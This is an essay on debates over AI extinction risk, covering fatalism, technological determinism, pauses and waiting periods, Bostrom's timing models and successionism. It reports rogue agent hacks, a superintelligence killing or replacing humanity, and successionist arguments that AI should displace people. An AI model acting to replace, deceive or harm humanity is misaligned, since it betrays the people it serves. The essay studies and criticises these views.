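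Yet Yudkowsky did not advise people to give up. When an imaginary questioner in the post asks whether dying with dignity means accepting death instead of fighting a hopeless battle, he replies, "Don't be ridiculous." He measured dignity by the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival (the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving), so each doubling of the odds earns one unit. Raising the chance from 50% to 67% therefore earns as much dignity as raising it from 0.1% to 0.2%.

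*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* explains the purpose of this scale. People who think that nothing they do has a decent chance of success often do nothing at all, even when some actions are better than others, and counting dignity gives them a goal they can reach. But the scale is a misleading measure of what is at stake, because the first of those improvements would save about 170 times as many lives on average as the second. Yudkowsky's own effort did not follow the scale. He wrote that he had fought hardest when the chance of survival seemed to be around 50%, and that he was now trying a little less hard.

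The post therefore does not meet the definition of fatalism, because Yudkowsky thought people's actions could change the odds. He combined a conditional warning with an extreme forecast that people would neither stop nor solve the problem. But a reader who sees "0%" may well behave like a fatalist. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply from the same month, accepts Yudkowsky's strategy but objects to the phrase "die with dignity", which usually refers to terminally ill patients ending their lives. It recommends thinking like a card player who is losing badly and plans around the few cards that could still win the game. Its author had recently spoken to a leading alignment researcher who had lost motivation after hearing Yudkowsky say repeatedly that every plan would fail.

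The card player's attitude has risks too. One reader answered that a player knows which cards are left in the deck, whereas nobody has a list of the ways to survive AI. Someone who wrongly believes they have found the only way to survive might do something reckless.

In 2022 Yudkowsky left people almost no hope, though he gave them plenty to do. That fault is easier to correct than Heidegger's, which was to offer some hope but almost nothing to do. Two years later, MIRI's April 2024 newsletter reported that the organization had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time but more hopeful, relatively speaking, about governments agreeing to halt frontier AI development (MIRI, 2024). It made public communication and policy its top priority. Whether such an agreement is feasible is a separate question, but a real fatalist would have had no reason to change priorities.

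### Salesmen and prophets

Some critics think even conditional warnings about AI do harm. In Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying*, Russell Johnson, who teaches religious studies at the University of Chicago, argues that visions of an AI apocalypse make the technology seem powerful and inevitable, which leads some people to conclude that they had better build it themselves. He compares this to François Truffaut's remark that antiwar films end up glorifying war, and describes a Super Bowl commercial in which Amazon promotes its assistant Alexa+ by showing it kill the actor Chris Hemsworth in several ways.

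Johnson draws on Emily Bender and Alex Hanna's book *The AI Con*, which accuses some of the people who issue warnings of using danger to advertise their products. He also cites the writer Adam Becker, who thinks that even sincere warnings serve the industry. There is some historical support for these criticisms. Soares told Bateman that he and his colleagues had sometimes talked with the founders of AI companies before the companies existed, and had often given advice that the founders ignored.

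Whether a warning can fairly be called advertising depends on what it says people must do to avoid disaster. Johnson notes that religious prophets tell people to repent and be spared, while AI researchers tell them to align AI with human values and be spared. A company can use the second message to raise money, because it calls for more research and funding. Yudkowsky and Soares instead say not to build superintelligence, which is a much harder message to raise money with, so the accusation fits them badly. Becker could still be right that their book makes AI more alluring, but Johnson supports this with comparisons to films and commercials rather than evidence about what investors or engineers did after reading it. If the effect is real, it is a reason to word warnings differently, but it is not evidence about whether a superintelligence would be dangerous.

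In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) makes the comparison with religion more systematic by identifying six stages in most stories about the end of the world: a corrupt present, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to humanity's survival, a rescue and a utopia. In the AI version, technologists promise an escape from imperfect bodies, people lose their jobs, a misaligned superintelligence threatens everyone, and a few researchers rescue humanity by solving alignment. Thelot concludes that the warnings are less important for policy and more interesting as an expression of ancient anxieties.

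This version combines claims that different people make. The promise of a digital paradise comes mainly from optimists such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Thelot describes the cataclysm as inevitable and necessary for paradise, but Yudkowsky and Soares think people can avoid it, and they warn that it would leave nobody alive to enjoy a paradise. The pattern is also too broad to distinguish myths from real dangers. One of Thelot's examples of a rescue is scientists diverting an asteroid at the last second. A government that discovered such an asteroid would be foolish to ignore it just because the story sounded biblical.

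Thelot's essay makes a better argument from a Wikipedia list of more than 200 dates predicted for the apocalypse, all of them wrong. The list could not include a correct prediction, because nobody would have survived to record it, and most of its entries come from religious traditions rather than from arguments about how a machine is trained. It still shows that sincere, confident people are often wrong about the end of the world, so Yudkowsky's confidence alone should count for very little.

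## Whether AI development can be stopped

Soares tells people not to build a superintelligence, which is useful advice only if they can follow it. Technological determinism, the thesis that technology develops by its own logic and dictates social change, implies that they cannot, because someone will build one whatever Soares says.

### How competition removes choices

In the social study of technology, "determinist" is mostly an insult. In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe tried to replace the insult with a set of claims that people could examine separately. Some are about technology's origins, namely that it develops somewhat independently of what anyone wants. Others are about its effects, namely that it shapes how people work, fight and govern. A person can accept one kind without the other, for example by believing that the car remade American cities but that Americans could have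 chosen trains.

Dafoe also thought that determinists and their opponents might each be right at a different scale. A historian who follows one design team for a year finds accidents and decisions that could have gone the other way, while one who compares continents over five centuries finds that nearly every state ended up with guns. Feenberg's example of email, which users added to a network designed for something else, is a small-scale case, so it doesn't refute a determinist's claim about centuries.

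Dafoe's mechanism, which he called "military–economic adaptationism", explains the large-scale pattern without any mysterious force. When societies compete for security and wealth, one that adopts a powerful technology becomes stronger or richer. Its rivals copy the technology, or they lose wars and markets to societies that have it. After enough rounds, most of the surviving societies use the technology, including some whose people never wanted it. Leaders make a decision at every step, but refusing would leave their societies so much weaker or poorer that it hardly feels like an option. Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, relied on a similar selection argument, and so do some accounts of gradual disempowerment.

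Milner and Solstad make a related argument about modern states, most of which rely on technology invented abroad. In *Technological Change and the International System*, they argue that when states compete harder, leaders become more willing to enact policies that speed up adoption, because they fear attack or coercion by more advanced countries. This argument concerns technology that already exists. Governments acting together have more freedom to decide whether a new technology gets built than a single government has to decide whether to buy one its neighbor already has, such as railway engines.

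Competition between societies makes a technology hard to stop only when the technology is much better than the next best option, the benefit comes soon enough to matter, and the rivals cannot agree on restraint and check that everyone is keeping to it. Japan was able to restrict guns while it had no rivals. The Tokugawa shoguns ended the country's civil wars in the early 1600s, kept most foreigners out and restricted gun making so tightly that Japanese firearms barely improved for two centuries. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan rearmed within a few decades.

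Selection also favors a technology only if its adopters survive it. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a superintelligence would kill the people who built it along with everyone else, so it would give them no advantage. A government convinced of this would have no competitive reason to build one, even if its rivals were trying, but one that thought it could keep control would still race. Whether AI development is inevitable therefore depends partly on whether leaders believe the warning.

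### The case from Mechanize

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make the fullest recent case for determinism in *The future of AI is already written*. They compare humanity to a stream that will reach the valley floor whatever barriers people put in its way. They conclude that AI agents able to replace workers entirely are inevitable, and that people can only choose whether to hasten their arrival or wait for someone else to build them. They look forward to full automation, which they expect to bring medical cures and vast wealth, and they close by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs at Mechanize.

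Ellul would have recognized Mechanize's picture of technological development as inevitable, but he would have hated where Mechanize expects it to lead. Others in the industry share Mechanize's belief in inevitability and its hope about the outcome. In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) coded 14 texts that leading AI executives published between 2017 and 2025. The dominant story combined utopian promises with claims that progress is inevitable, though the executives differed widely.

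Barnett and colleagues begin with inventions that several people made at about the same time. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the modern process for smelting aluminum in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Robert Merton, who introduced Ellul's book, thought such coincidences were normal in science and that discoveries made only once needed special explanation. Barnett and colleagues add that enough computing power to train GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained the model in 2022.

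Simultaneous invention is good evidence that individual inventors matter less than people think. Gray would have invented the telephone without Bell, and if an AI researcher resigns in protest, someone else will probably do the same work. But Hall and Héroult, who independently discovered the same process for making aluminum, were working on a problem that many people wanted solved and no government had forbidden, so their case is not evidence about what happens when governments agree to stop something. Lists of simultaneous inventions also omit everything that people could have invented and didn't.

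The other main argument is that isolated civilizations converge. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and professional armies. Barnett and colleagues infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution. They list the wheel among the inventions that distant civilizations made independently.

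The wheel was a poor example. In a reply called *Technocalvinism*, Drago points out that people in Mexico put wheels on toys but never on carts, although the Maya built raised roads, one of them over sixty miles long. Some historians attribute this to a lack of suitable animals. Drago answers that people could have pushed wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded cargo onto the animals' backs. His title refers to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before people are born whom to save. Drago has a stake in the dispute because he co-founded a company that builds AI to help people compete with automation.

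The Spanish conquest that began in 1519 is a bigger problem for the convergence argument. The Aztec empire fell within two years, partly because the Spanish had steel, horses and guns. In ten thousand years, the two civilizations had not converged on the technologies that mattered most in a war between them. Dafoe's mechanism explains this better than a fixed path does, because the Aztecs had no European rivals to copy or lose to until the Spanish landed.

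### Reactors, clones and bombs

Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that people have held some technologies back. The United States nearly stopped building nuclear power stations, but they say this was easy because coal, gas and dams could supply electricity at a similar price. They concede that human cloning looks like a counterexample, but argue that cloning would take many decades or even centuries to give anyone a large advantage and has been feasible for only about one generation. They think the proper test is a technology with quick benefits that nothing else can provide, such as nuclear weapons, which many countries built despite international efforts to stop them.

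They also list bans that failed. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored printers but could not contain Protestantism. Britain outlawed the export of industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the US government tried to restrict strong encryption and gave up within five years. The list is selective, since China kept silk making from spreading west for centuries by threatening to execute anyone who revealed the method.

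Drago complains that Barnett and colleagues first claimed that technologies appear almost as soon as they become possible, then narrowed the claim to technologies that give a decisive advantage. He calls the narrower claim unfalsifiable because whenever people hold a technology back, a determinist can reply that it must not have been decisive, just as a follower of Ellul can explain any outcome of a city's ban on cars. The objection is fair if nobody defines "decisive" beforehand, but a determinist who states in advance how large and how fast an advantage must be has made a claim that historical evidence can refute. The objection is also less fair to what Barnett and colleagues say about cloning, because a cloned child takes twenty years to grow up whether or not governments ban the procedure.

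Nuclear weapons are a relevant precedent by any reasonable standard, and efforts to limit them have had mixed results. Nine countries have them. Many others, including Germany and Japan, could build them but have chosen not to, and the world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the 1980s to about 12,000. Inspections and American military protection both helped. Agreements without inspections have done worse. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons, which included no inspections, and then ran an enormous secret program.

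How encouraging this is depends on the danger AI poses. If the worry is that reckless owners will misuse it, nine owners are much better than ninety. But Soares thinks a single superintelligence, built anywhere, would kill everyone. By that standard, the effort to control nuclear weapons failed in July 1945, when the United States tested the first bomb.

Most of Drago's examples are of people speeding up a technology. Governments subsidized solar panels for years before they could compete with coal. OpenAI began as a nonprofit funded by donors who expected no return, and Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, although keeping it secret might have been more profitable. These examples are good evidence that people can influence when powerful AI arrives. But stopping a technology is harder than speeding it up, because one rich donor can speed it up, while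 a ban has to bind every laboratory that might break it. The examples therefore support Drago's plan to develop AI that assists workers before AI that replaces them more than they support preventing anyone from building a superintelligence.

Jan Kulveit, who researches gradual disempowerment, objected for a different reason, arguing that the stream metaphor treats humanity's poor coordination as permanent. People might get better at coordinating, he suggested, perhaps with the help of AI designed for that purpose. One reader answered that such a change could take centuries, whereas AI may cause trouble within decades. Neither can show how fast coordination could improve, but any delay in AI development would allow more time for it.

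### If only the date is open

Barnett and colleagues concede that delay may be possible, and they founded a company to speed up AI development, which assumes that the timing can change. Drago thinks their recruiting is inconsistent with their theory and compares them to Karl Marx, who called revolution a law of history and then wrote a pamphlet urging people to start one. The charge isn't quite right, because someone can be sure that a thing will happen and still want it sooner. But if the timing matters enough to justify founding a company, it could also matter enough to justify a treaty to delay AI.

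*Water Above the Ocean*, a reply by a self-described technodeterminist, develops this point. Its author believes that a society's methods of production largely determine what it is like, and accepts for the sake of argument that automation will come. But the author argues that an inevitable change can happen in very different ways. In the author's example, the British Empire was bound to break up, but Canada became independent slowly and peacefully, while India's independence displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. The author also warns that delay would harm people, because self-driving cars and new medicines would save lives.

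The possibility of slowing AI development weakens the link between determinism and fatalism. Even a determinist has a reason to care about speed if researchers might solve the alignment problem in the extra time. But a warning that depends on nobody ever building a superintelligence is still open to the determinist's objection, because it would require a permanent ban, or at least one that lasts until people know how to build one safely.

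### A six-week delay

Anthropic's recent decisions are a small test of how far a company can slow AI development despite competition. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still considers stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build the technology first, but he wants to slow down. He announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining (the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data) from November 2026 to January 2027. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from teams that make models more capable to projects such as alignment.

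*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) described an earlier pause in September. Amodei said that no incident prompted the November delay and that the company wanted better security and alignment before it trained a more powerful model. On LessWrong, a reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one training run and was due for a gap before the next. Outsiders cannot check this, which would be a serious defect in a pause that rivals were supposed to trust.

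If the delay is real, competition did not force Anthropic to train as fast as it could. But Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company can accept a delay that is shorter than its lead, or one it expects to make up. This fits Dafoe's mechanism fairly well, since a company loses by holding back only when it does so long enough for a rival to benefit.

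The 42-day delay will probably make very little difference to when dangerous AI arrives. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic's researchers keep working with the models they already have. If the new model would have made their research 5% faster, to use an invented figure, working without it for 42 days would set them back about two days.

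Amodei also promised an experiment that could matter more, in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. He wants a law that would require every company to wait 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, simulated such waits with the AI Futures Project's own model of AI progress, so their results are not an independent check on Lifland's.

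| Measure | Lifland: median delay | Gould and Bostock: delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities | Not estimated |
| 14-day wait after each new model | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work | 37 days |
| Longer wait after each new model | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months (60–90 days) | 126 days (60 days) |

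A waiting period delays progress by more than its own length because it applies again to each new model. The effect is limited, though, because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei wrote in an earlier essay that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, a one-year delay would require waiting about 174 days after every model. The necessary wait is probably longer, since a 60-day wait causes less delay per day of waiting than a 14-day wait.

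The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometers an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and had likened Amodei's first proposal to slowing to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he corrects the 50 to 85 and says that the driver needs to stop. The comparison assumes that nobody else is driving, which Amodei disputes.

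### Stopping alone and stopping together

Another reader of StanislavKrym's post explained why a company worried about AI might keep building it. Suppose its leaders think AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if they build it and a 60% chance if a less careful rival does. Stopping alone would then double the chance of disaster from 20% to 40%. But if every company stopped, the risk would fall to nearly zero for as long as the agreement held, so the leaders would have a strong reason to stop together. These estimates could be wrong, because every company may believe it is more careful than its rivals, and they cannot all be right.

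In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which says that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for a shared slowdown. A signatory can accept everything Dafoe wrote about competition and still think that an agreement could remove the pressure if everyone could verify that the others were complying.

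A slowdown in the United States would slow China too, as *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues, because Chinese companies train some of their models on the output of American ones and may also steal algorithms and whole models. But it could not hold China back indefinitely. Amodei puts the American lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, while Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume research, but only as fast as needed to keep the United States from falling behind.

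### Checkpoints

People can make decisions about AI in stages. A company needs chips before it can train a model, and it decides later whether to use the model internally, sell it or give it access to other systems. Each step is one of the several chances to intervene that Swoboda and colleagues considered. Barnett and colleagues' evidence is about centuries of invention, so it has little bearing on whether an inspector can stop one training run.

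Amodei's proposed law would require companies to assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally. Outside experts would test the model, and the government could block its training, internal use or release. For this to work, somebody has to recognize that a model is dangerous and be willing to stop it while rivals continue. METR has doubts about whether Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, which suggests that recognizing danger is a weak point. Lifland supports giving governments the power to block models but expects disputes over their judgments, and he sees more promise in capping the computing power that companies use for AI research. An inspector could check compliance with a cap without deciding whether a model is dangerous.

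Far more people can slow AI down after a release than before it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call AI transformative but expect the pace of its effects to be limited more by how fast people and organizations can change than by technical progress. They use the term "technological determinism" only for the belief that a superintelligence would overcome these obstacles, which they attribute to many AI chief executives. They think existing institutions provide stability but need serious reform, and that society should invest much more in its ability to withstand harm.

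A drug that an AI system designs in an afternoon still needs trials, a regulator's approval and doctors who will prescribe it. Such delays are a strong reply to Barnett and colleagues, who expect automation to spread through virtually every job. This reply is weaker where competition is fierce, because a defense ministry that normally takes ten years to approve a weapon may take ten weeks if an enemy is already using one. It is weakest inside an AI company, which can use a new model to work on designing the next one without waiting for a customer or, unless there is a law like Amodei's, for anyone's permission.

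## Nostalgia, transhumanism and machine successors

People who want to slow down a technology are often accused of wanting to return to the past. This was a fair criticism of Ellul when he praised the ancient Greeks. A nostalgic critic compares the best features of an earlier way of life, often that of craftsmen or peasants, with the worst of the present, and leaves out the hunger and child mortality of the past.

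The things a critic feels nostalgic for may also be products of technology. *The penalty of Adams* (Ćirković, 2026) gives the example of the English countryside that Wordsworth and Tolkien loved, which was bog and swamp until people drained it. Ćirković, an astronomer who defends transhumanism, the view that humans should use technology to exceed their biological limits, also quotes the historian Thomas Macaulay. Macaulay observed in 1848 that strangers could enjoy the lakes and waterfalls of the Scottish Highlands only once there were roads, bridges and little danger of being murdered on the way.

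The founders of AI risk research mostly wanted more technology than their contemporaries did, though a few opponents of AI reject industrial society altogether.

### A lost future

Nick Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* made the AI argument widely known, is a transhumanist. His writings look forward to immortal, superintelligent "posthumans" whose lives are full of pleasure. He defines an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The second half of the definition covers catastrophes in which nobody dies. If humanity lived forever in well-fed farming villages and never developed advanced technology, Bostrom would count this permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe, while a nostalgic critic might welcome it.

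Bostrom's 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste" argues that a utilitarian should accept a very long delay in settling space if it makes the future safer. During the delay, stars burn energy that could have supported an enormous number of happy lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses almost none of the lives that are possible, while extinction loses all of them. If a space-settling civilization would last a billion years, raising the chance that it comes to exist by one percentage point is worth about as much as 10 million years of its existence.

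Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a ban, are not trying to restore an older world either. Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that they seem to favor building superintelligence eventually, after a presumably very long delay and with the help of genetically engineered geniuses.

A separate dispute concerns how much of the badness of extinction lies in the lost future. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) distinguishes going extinct from being extinct. Nearly everyone agrees that going extinct would be bad if people suffered or died early. On what Torres calls equivalence views, nothing else about extinction is bad. On further-loss views, extinction is also bad because it prevents everything that people might have gone on to do or enjoy. Pro-extinctionists think it would be better if humanity no longer existed, though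 most reject killing anyone to bring this about.

Torres illustrates the difference between the views with two imagined superintelligences. One kills everybody, and the other uses good philosophical arguments to persuade everybody to stop having children, so that the species dies out over 120 years.

| View | The AI kills everyone | The AI persuades everyone to stop having children |
|---|---|---|
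| Equivalence | Terrible, because of the suffering and early deaths | Not bad |
| Further-loss | Worse still, because the future is lost too | Still very bad |
| Pro-extinctionist | The killing is terrible, but the empty world afterward is an improvement | Good |

Bostrom's concern for posthumans and distant galaxies is a further-loss view, but the loss doesn't have to be technological. Anders thought extinction would inflict a "second death" on everyone who had ever lived, because nobody would remember them. Jonas thought morality would vanish with humans, the only creatures known to be able to take responsibility for what they do. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler mentions singing, dancing, friendship and jokes among the things that would be lost. A person can therefore think human extinction is much worse than eight billion separate deaths without wanting to become posthuman.

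### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom's latest work makes it even harder to call him nostalgic. He compares building a superintelligence to risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die, whereas people who favor a pause often compare it to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse aging if it went well.

His simplest model assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. If medicine kept everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live for about another 1,400 years. Launching a superintelligence that kills everybody with probability *x* then raises life expectancy if

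(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. People could also wait, as a patient might wait for a better surgeon. In most of Bostrom's cases the best delay is less than ten years. The longest delays are best when safety research makes slow but useful progress, since very fast progress soon makes waiting unnecessary and very slow progress makes it pointless. He often favors moving quickly until the system is ready, then pausing briefly before fully deploying it.

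The model differs so much from Bostrom's 2003 argument because it counts only people who are alive today. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or nearly 0.8% of the population. By a rough calculation, a year's delay therefore benefits existing people only if it lowers the risk by about 0.8 percentage points. Lowering the risk by one percentage point justifies little more than one year of delay, compared with 10 million years when Bostrom counted everyone who might ever live. In an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he warns that an overall verdict would have to include other important factors, and says he left out the analysis of existential risk to keep the paper from getting even longer.

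The 97% also depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If a superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, the acceptable risk would fall to 33%. And because the model uses only averages, killing 97 of every 100 people so that the other three could live for 1,400 years would count as acceptable, since the average would be 42 years. Few people would agree to that. Bostrom's more elaborate models give less weight to additional years, but he still concludes that high risks are often worth accepting. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls this kind of argument for speeding up AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

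The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has made a cruder version of the argument. The Effective Altruism Forum post *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x risk* quotes his claim that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder" if people stopped that AI from being built. He also listed "existential risk" among the ideas he considers enemies of progress, although the philosopher who popularized the term shares much of his enthusiasm.

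### Worthy successors

Bostrom defines existential risk as a threat to intelligent life that originated on Earth, which doesn't have to be human. Torres notes that Bostrom has also defined "humanity" this broadly. Under that definition, "humanity" would survive even if a superintelligence killed everybody and took their place. Most people who agree that humanity must not go extinct probably mean *Homo sapiens*, so they may agree with a transhumanist about much less than they think.

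Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity. The roboticist Hans Moravec called future machines "mind children" and "ourselves in more potent form". Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, believes succession to AI is inevitable. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes him as saying that the machines may "displace us from existence" and that people should not resist. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" in 2015 for disagreeing with him about letting digital minds take over.

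Vox's reporter also attended an invitation-only symposium in New York in September 2025 on how to build a "Worthy Successor", along with employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. One researcher from a major AI company cheerfully told her that he didn't mind if humans failed to survive, because AI systems had learned from human writing and the human spirit would live on in them. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* reports that the journalist David A. Price calls such people "cheerful apocalyptics". Nobody knows how many there are, and the guests at one symposium are poor evidence about the whole industry. Some of the guests also preferred merging with AI to being replaced by it.

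Dan Faggella, who organized the symposium, compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it. He thinks consciousness may be the most precious thing in the universe, and that if AI can carry it farther and experience kinds of bliss that people cannot imagine, people should let it. His argument fails if the machines feel nothing, because replacing humanity with them would then end the consciousness he wants to preserve. Even if AI systems are conscious, this is at most a reason to create more conscious beings, and it doesn't justify ending humanity. A commenter on *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism*, who defends a mild form of the idea, accepts part of this point. The commenter makes a comparison with forests, and would happily replace many poor ones with a magnificent new kind, but not every forest on Earth, because variety is valuable too.

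Ćirković makes the same point from biology. Bacteria did not die out when more complex cells evolved, and birds flourished alongside mammals. He adds that most transhumanists consider human extinction neither necessary nor desirable. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks progress requires replacement, but it is much less convincing when he uses it to dismiss the fear that AI will exterminate people. Humans have wiped out many species simply by taking their habitat, and the AI risk argument is about a system's goals and capabilities, not its place in evolution.

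The comparison with children appeals to people because parents expect their children to outlive them and change the world. Sutton says people guide and teach their children but eventually let them become their own beings. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Ćirković quotes, adds that natural selection favors creatures that help even very strange descendants. But it does so because descendants carry their genes, and an AI system carries none. Natural selection is also a poor guide to morality, since it often favors cruelty. And a child usually resembles its parents enough to care about some of the same things, while the central question in alignment is whether an AI system would.

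Page's accusation of speciesism is partly right, because if an AI system could suffer, it would be wrong to ignore its pain merely because it was made of silicon. But people who oppose racism want every race to receive equal consideration, and nobody infers that one race should replace the others. By the same reasoning, the accusation supports sharing the world with conscious machines, if there are any, rather than handing it over to them.

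Some successionists appeal to a law of nature. Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded effective accelerationism, has faith that the universe tends toward ever more intelligent systems and wants people to help it along. Even if he is right about the tendency, it doesn't follow that the result is good. Transhumanists already reject this kind of inference in the case of death, which they don't welcome even though it is inevitable.

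Jan Kulveit asks why the idea spreads even though these arguments are fairly weak. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, he suggests that it relieves a conflict between beliefs. Most people who build AI have heard that it could destroy humanity, yet they want to think of themselves as good. They may also be sad at the prospect of becoming obsolete and not want to be on the losing side of history. Seeing replacement by AI as a glorious next step lets them think of themselves as heroes and feel hopeful about the future. Kulveit expects this conflict to be strongest among people close to the AI companies, though he thinks more of them relieve it by telling themselves that the good guys should build AI first.

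This is plausible, but Kulveit offers no survey or experiment to support it. It would also be a bad way to refute anyone, because a skeptic could explain fear of AI the same way, by pointing out that people who believe they are helping to save the world also get to be heroes. Kulveit knows that this kind of explanation does not show whether a belief is true, and he lists his objections separately. His best objection is that successionists defend the modest claim that some handover might someday be good, then act as if they had defended the handover that competing companies are likely to produce.

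### Faith in a technological utopia

AI risk researchers who want a posthuman future are not nostalgic, but that wish exposes them to a different criticism. In 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Torres named a group of seven movements "TESCREAL", an acronym that covers transhumanism, effective altruism, longtermism (which gives great moral weight to the distant future) and four others. They argued that these movements inherited ideas from twentieth-century eugenics and that a shared dream of utopia drives the effort to build artificial general intelligence. On their account, talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps companies avoid responsibility for present harms. They want researchers to build systems that have well-defined tasks and can be tested for safety.

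The dispute is old and bitter. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, recalls the computer scientist Scott Aaronson telling an audience in 2022 that the two communities "despise each other".

Gebru and Torres have identified a mistake that closely resembles nostalgia. Utopians compare the real present with an imaginary future, much as nostalgic writers compare it with an imaginary past. Both can choose what to imagine and leave out the drawbacks. Utopians are even harder to correct, because historians can find out who did the manual labor in ancient Athens, but nobody can check a description of the year 3000. Bostrom's surgery argument has this weakness, because it relies mostly on the promise of 1,400 more years of life to justify a 97% risk of killing everybody, which would otherwise look insane.

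The warning about AI passes the same test because it doesn't depend on a utopian future. Even if nobody ever becomes posthuman or leaves the solar system, a coding agent could learn the wrong goal, and if a much more powerful system did so, more than eight billion people could die. Torres is skeptical that a superintelligence would kill everyone and, with some qualifications, holds an equivalence view, but still thinks that such a catastrophe would be "unimaginably terrible" and that people should try to prevent it.

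Faith in utopia affects how AI compares with other dangers. Some longtermists estimate that at least 10^58 digital people could live in the future. With numbers that large, even a tiny reduction in extinction risk seems to matter more than malaria or war. In a 2013 essay that Torres quotes, Peter Singer, Nick Beckstead and Matthew Wage wrote that billions of painful deaths would be "by far, not the worst thing about human extinction". A reader who rejects the utopia can still fear AI, but should weigh it against other things that kill people alive now.

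Utopian hopes also influence some texts more than others. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares MIRI's *The Problem* with Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" and a statement by DAIR, Gebru's research institute. Only Andreessen expected technology to solve every material problem, and he often dismissed critics as "Luddites". MIRI emphasized safety and survival, while DAIR wanted technology that serves marginalized communities and the freedom to refuse harmful systems. Three documents cannot represent three movements, but the case against superintelligence in *The Problem* relies little on transhumanism. Readers may still want to know what kind of future MIRI's founders hope for once the danger has passed.

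Showing that an idea has roots in eugenics doesn't refute it, because a claim about how engineers train AI is true or false regardless of who first worried about it. The history is more relevant to what successionists and transhumanists want to do. At the New York event, a biologist told Vox's reporter that only a select group of people would make it through the merger with AI, a clear example of the eugenic thinking that Gebru and Torres criticize.

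Adam Becker's book *More Everything Forever* attacks much the same movements, and Ćirković accuses him of contradicting himself by calling superintelligence a fantasy while demanding regulation to stop companies from building it. But it can make sense to regulate the pursuit of something impossible, because the attempt can still do harm, as when an alchemist trying to make gold poisons his neighbors with mercury. Ćirković's stronger argument is that any future Becker might prefer also requires humanity to survive.

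### Fear of knowledge

Others accuse AI pessimists of having too little faith in technology. An essay on the website Human Progress begins with a popular cartoon of a language model as a Shoggoth, a monster invented by the horror writer H. P. Lovecraft, wearing a smiley-face mask. The mask stands for the training that makes a chatbot polite. In Lovecraft's stories, scientists uncover truths nobody should have learned, and the narrator of "The Call of Cthulhu" predicts that people will either go mad or flee into "a new dark age". The essay compares this with Yudkowsky's wish to outlaw AI research and, if necessary, bomb data centers, and calls both attitudes anti-Enlightenment.

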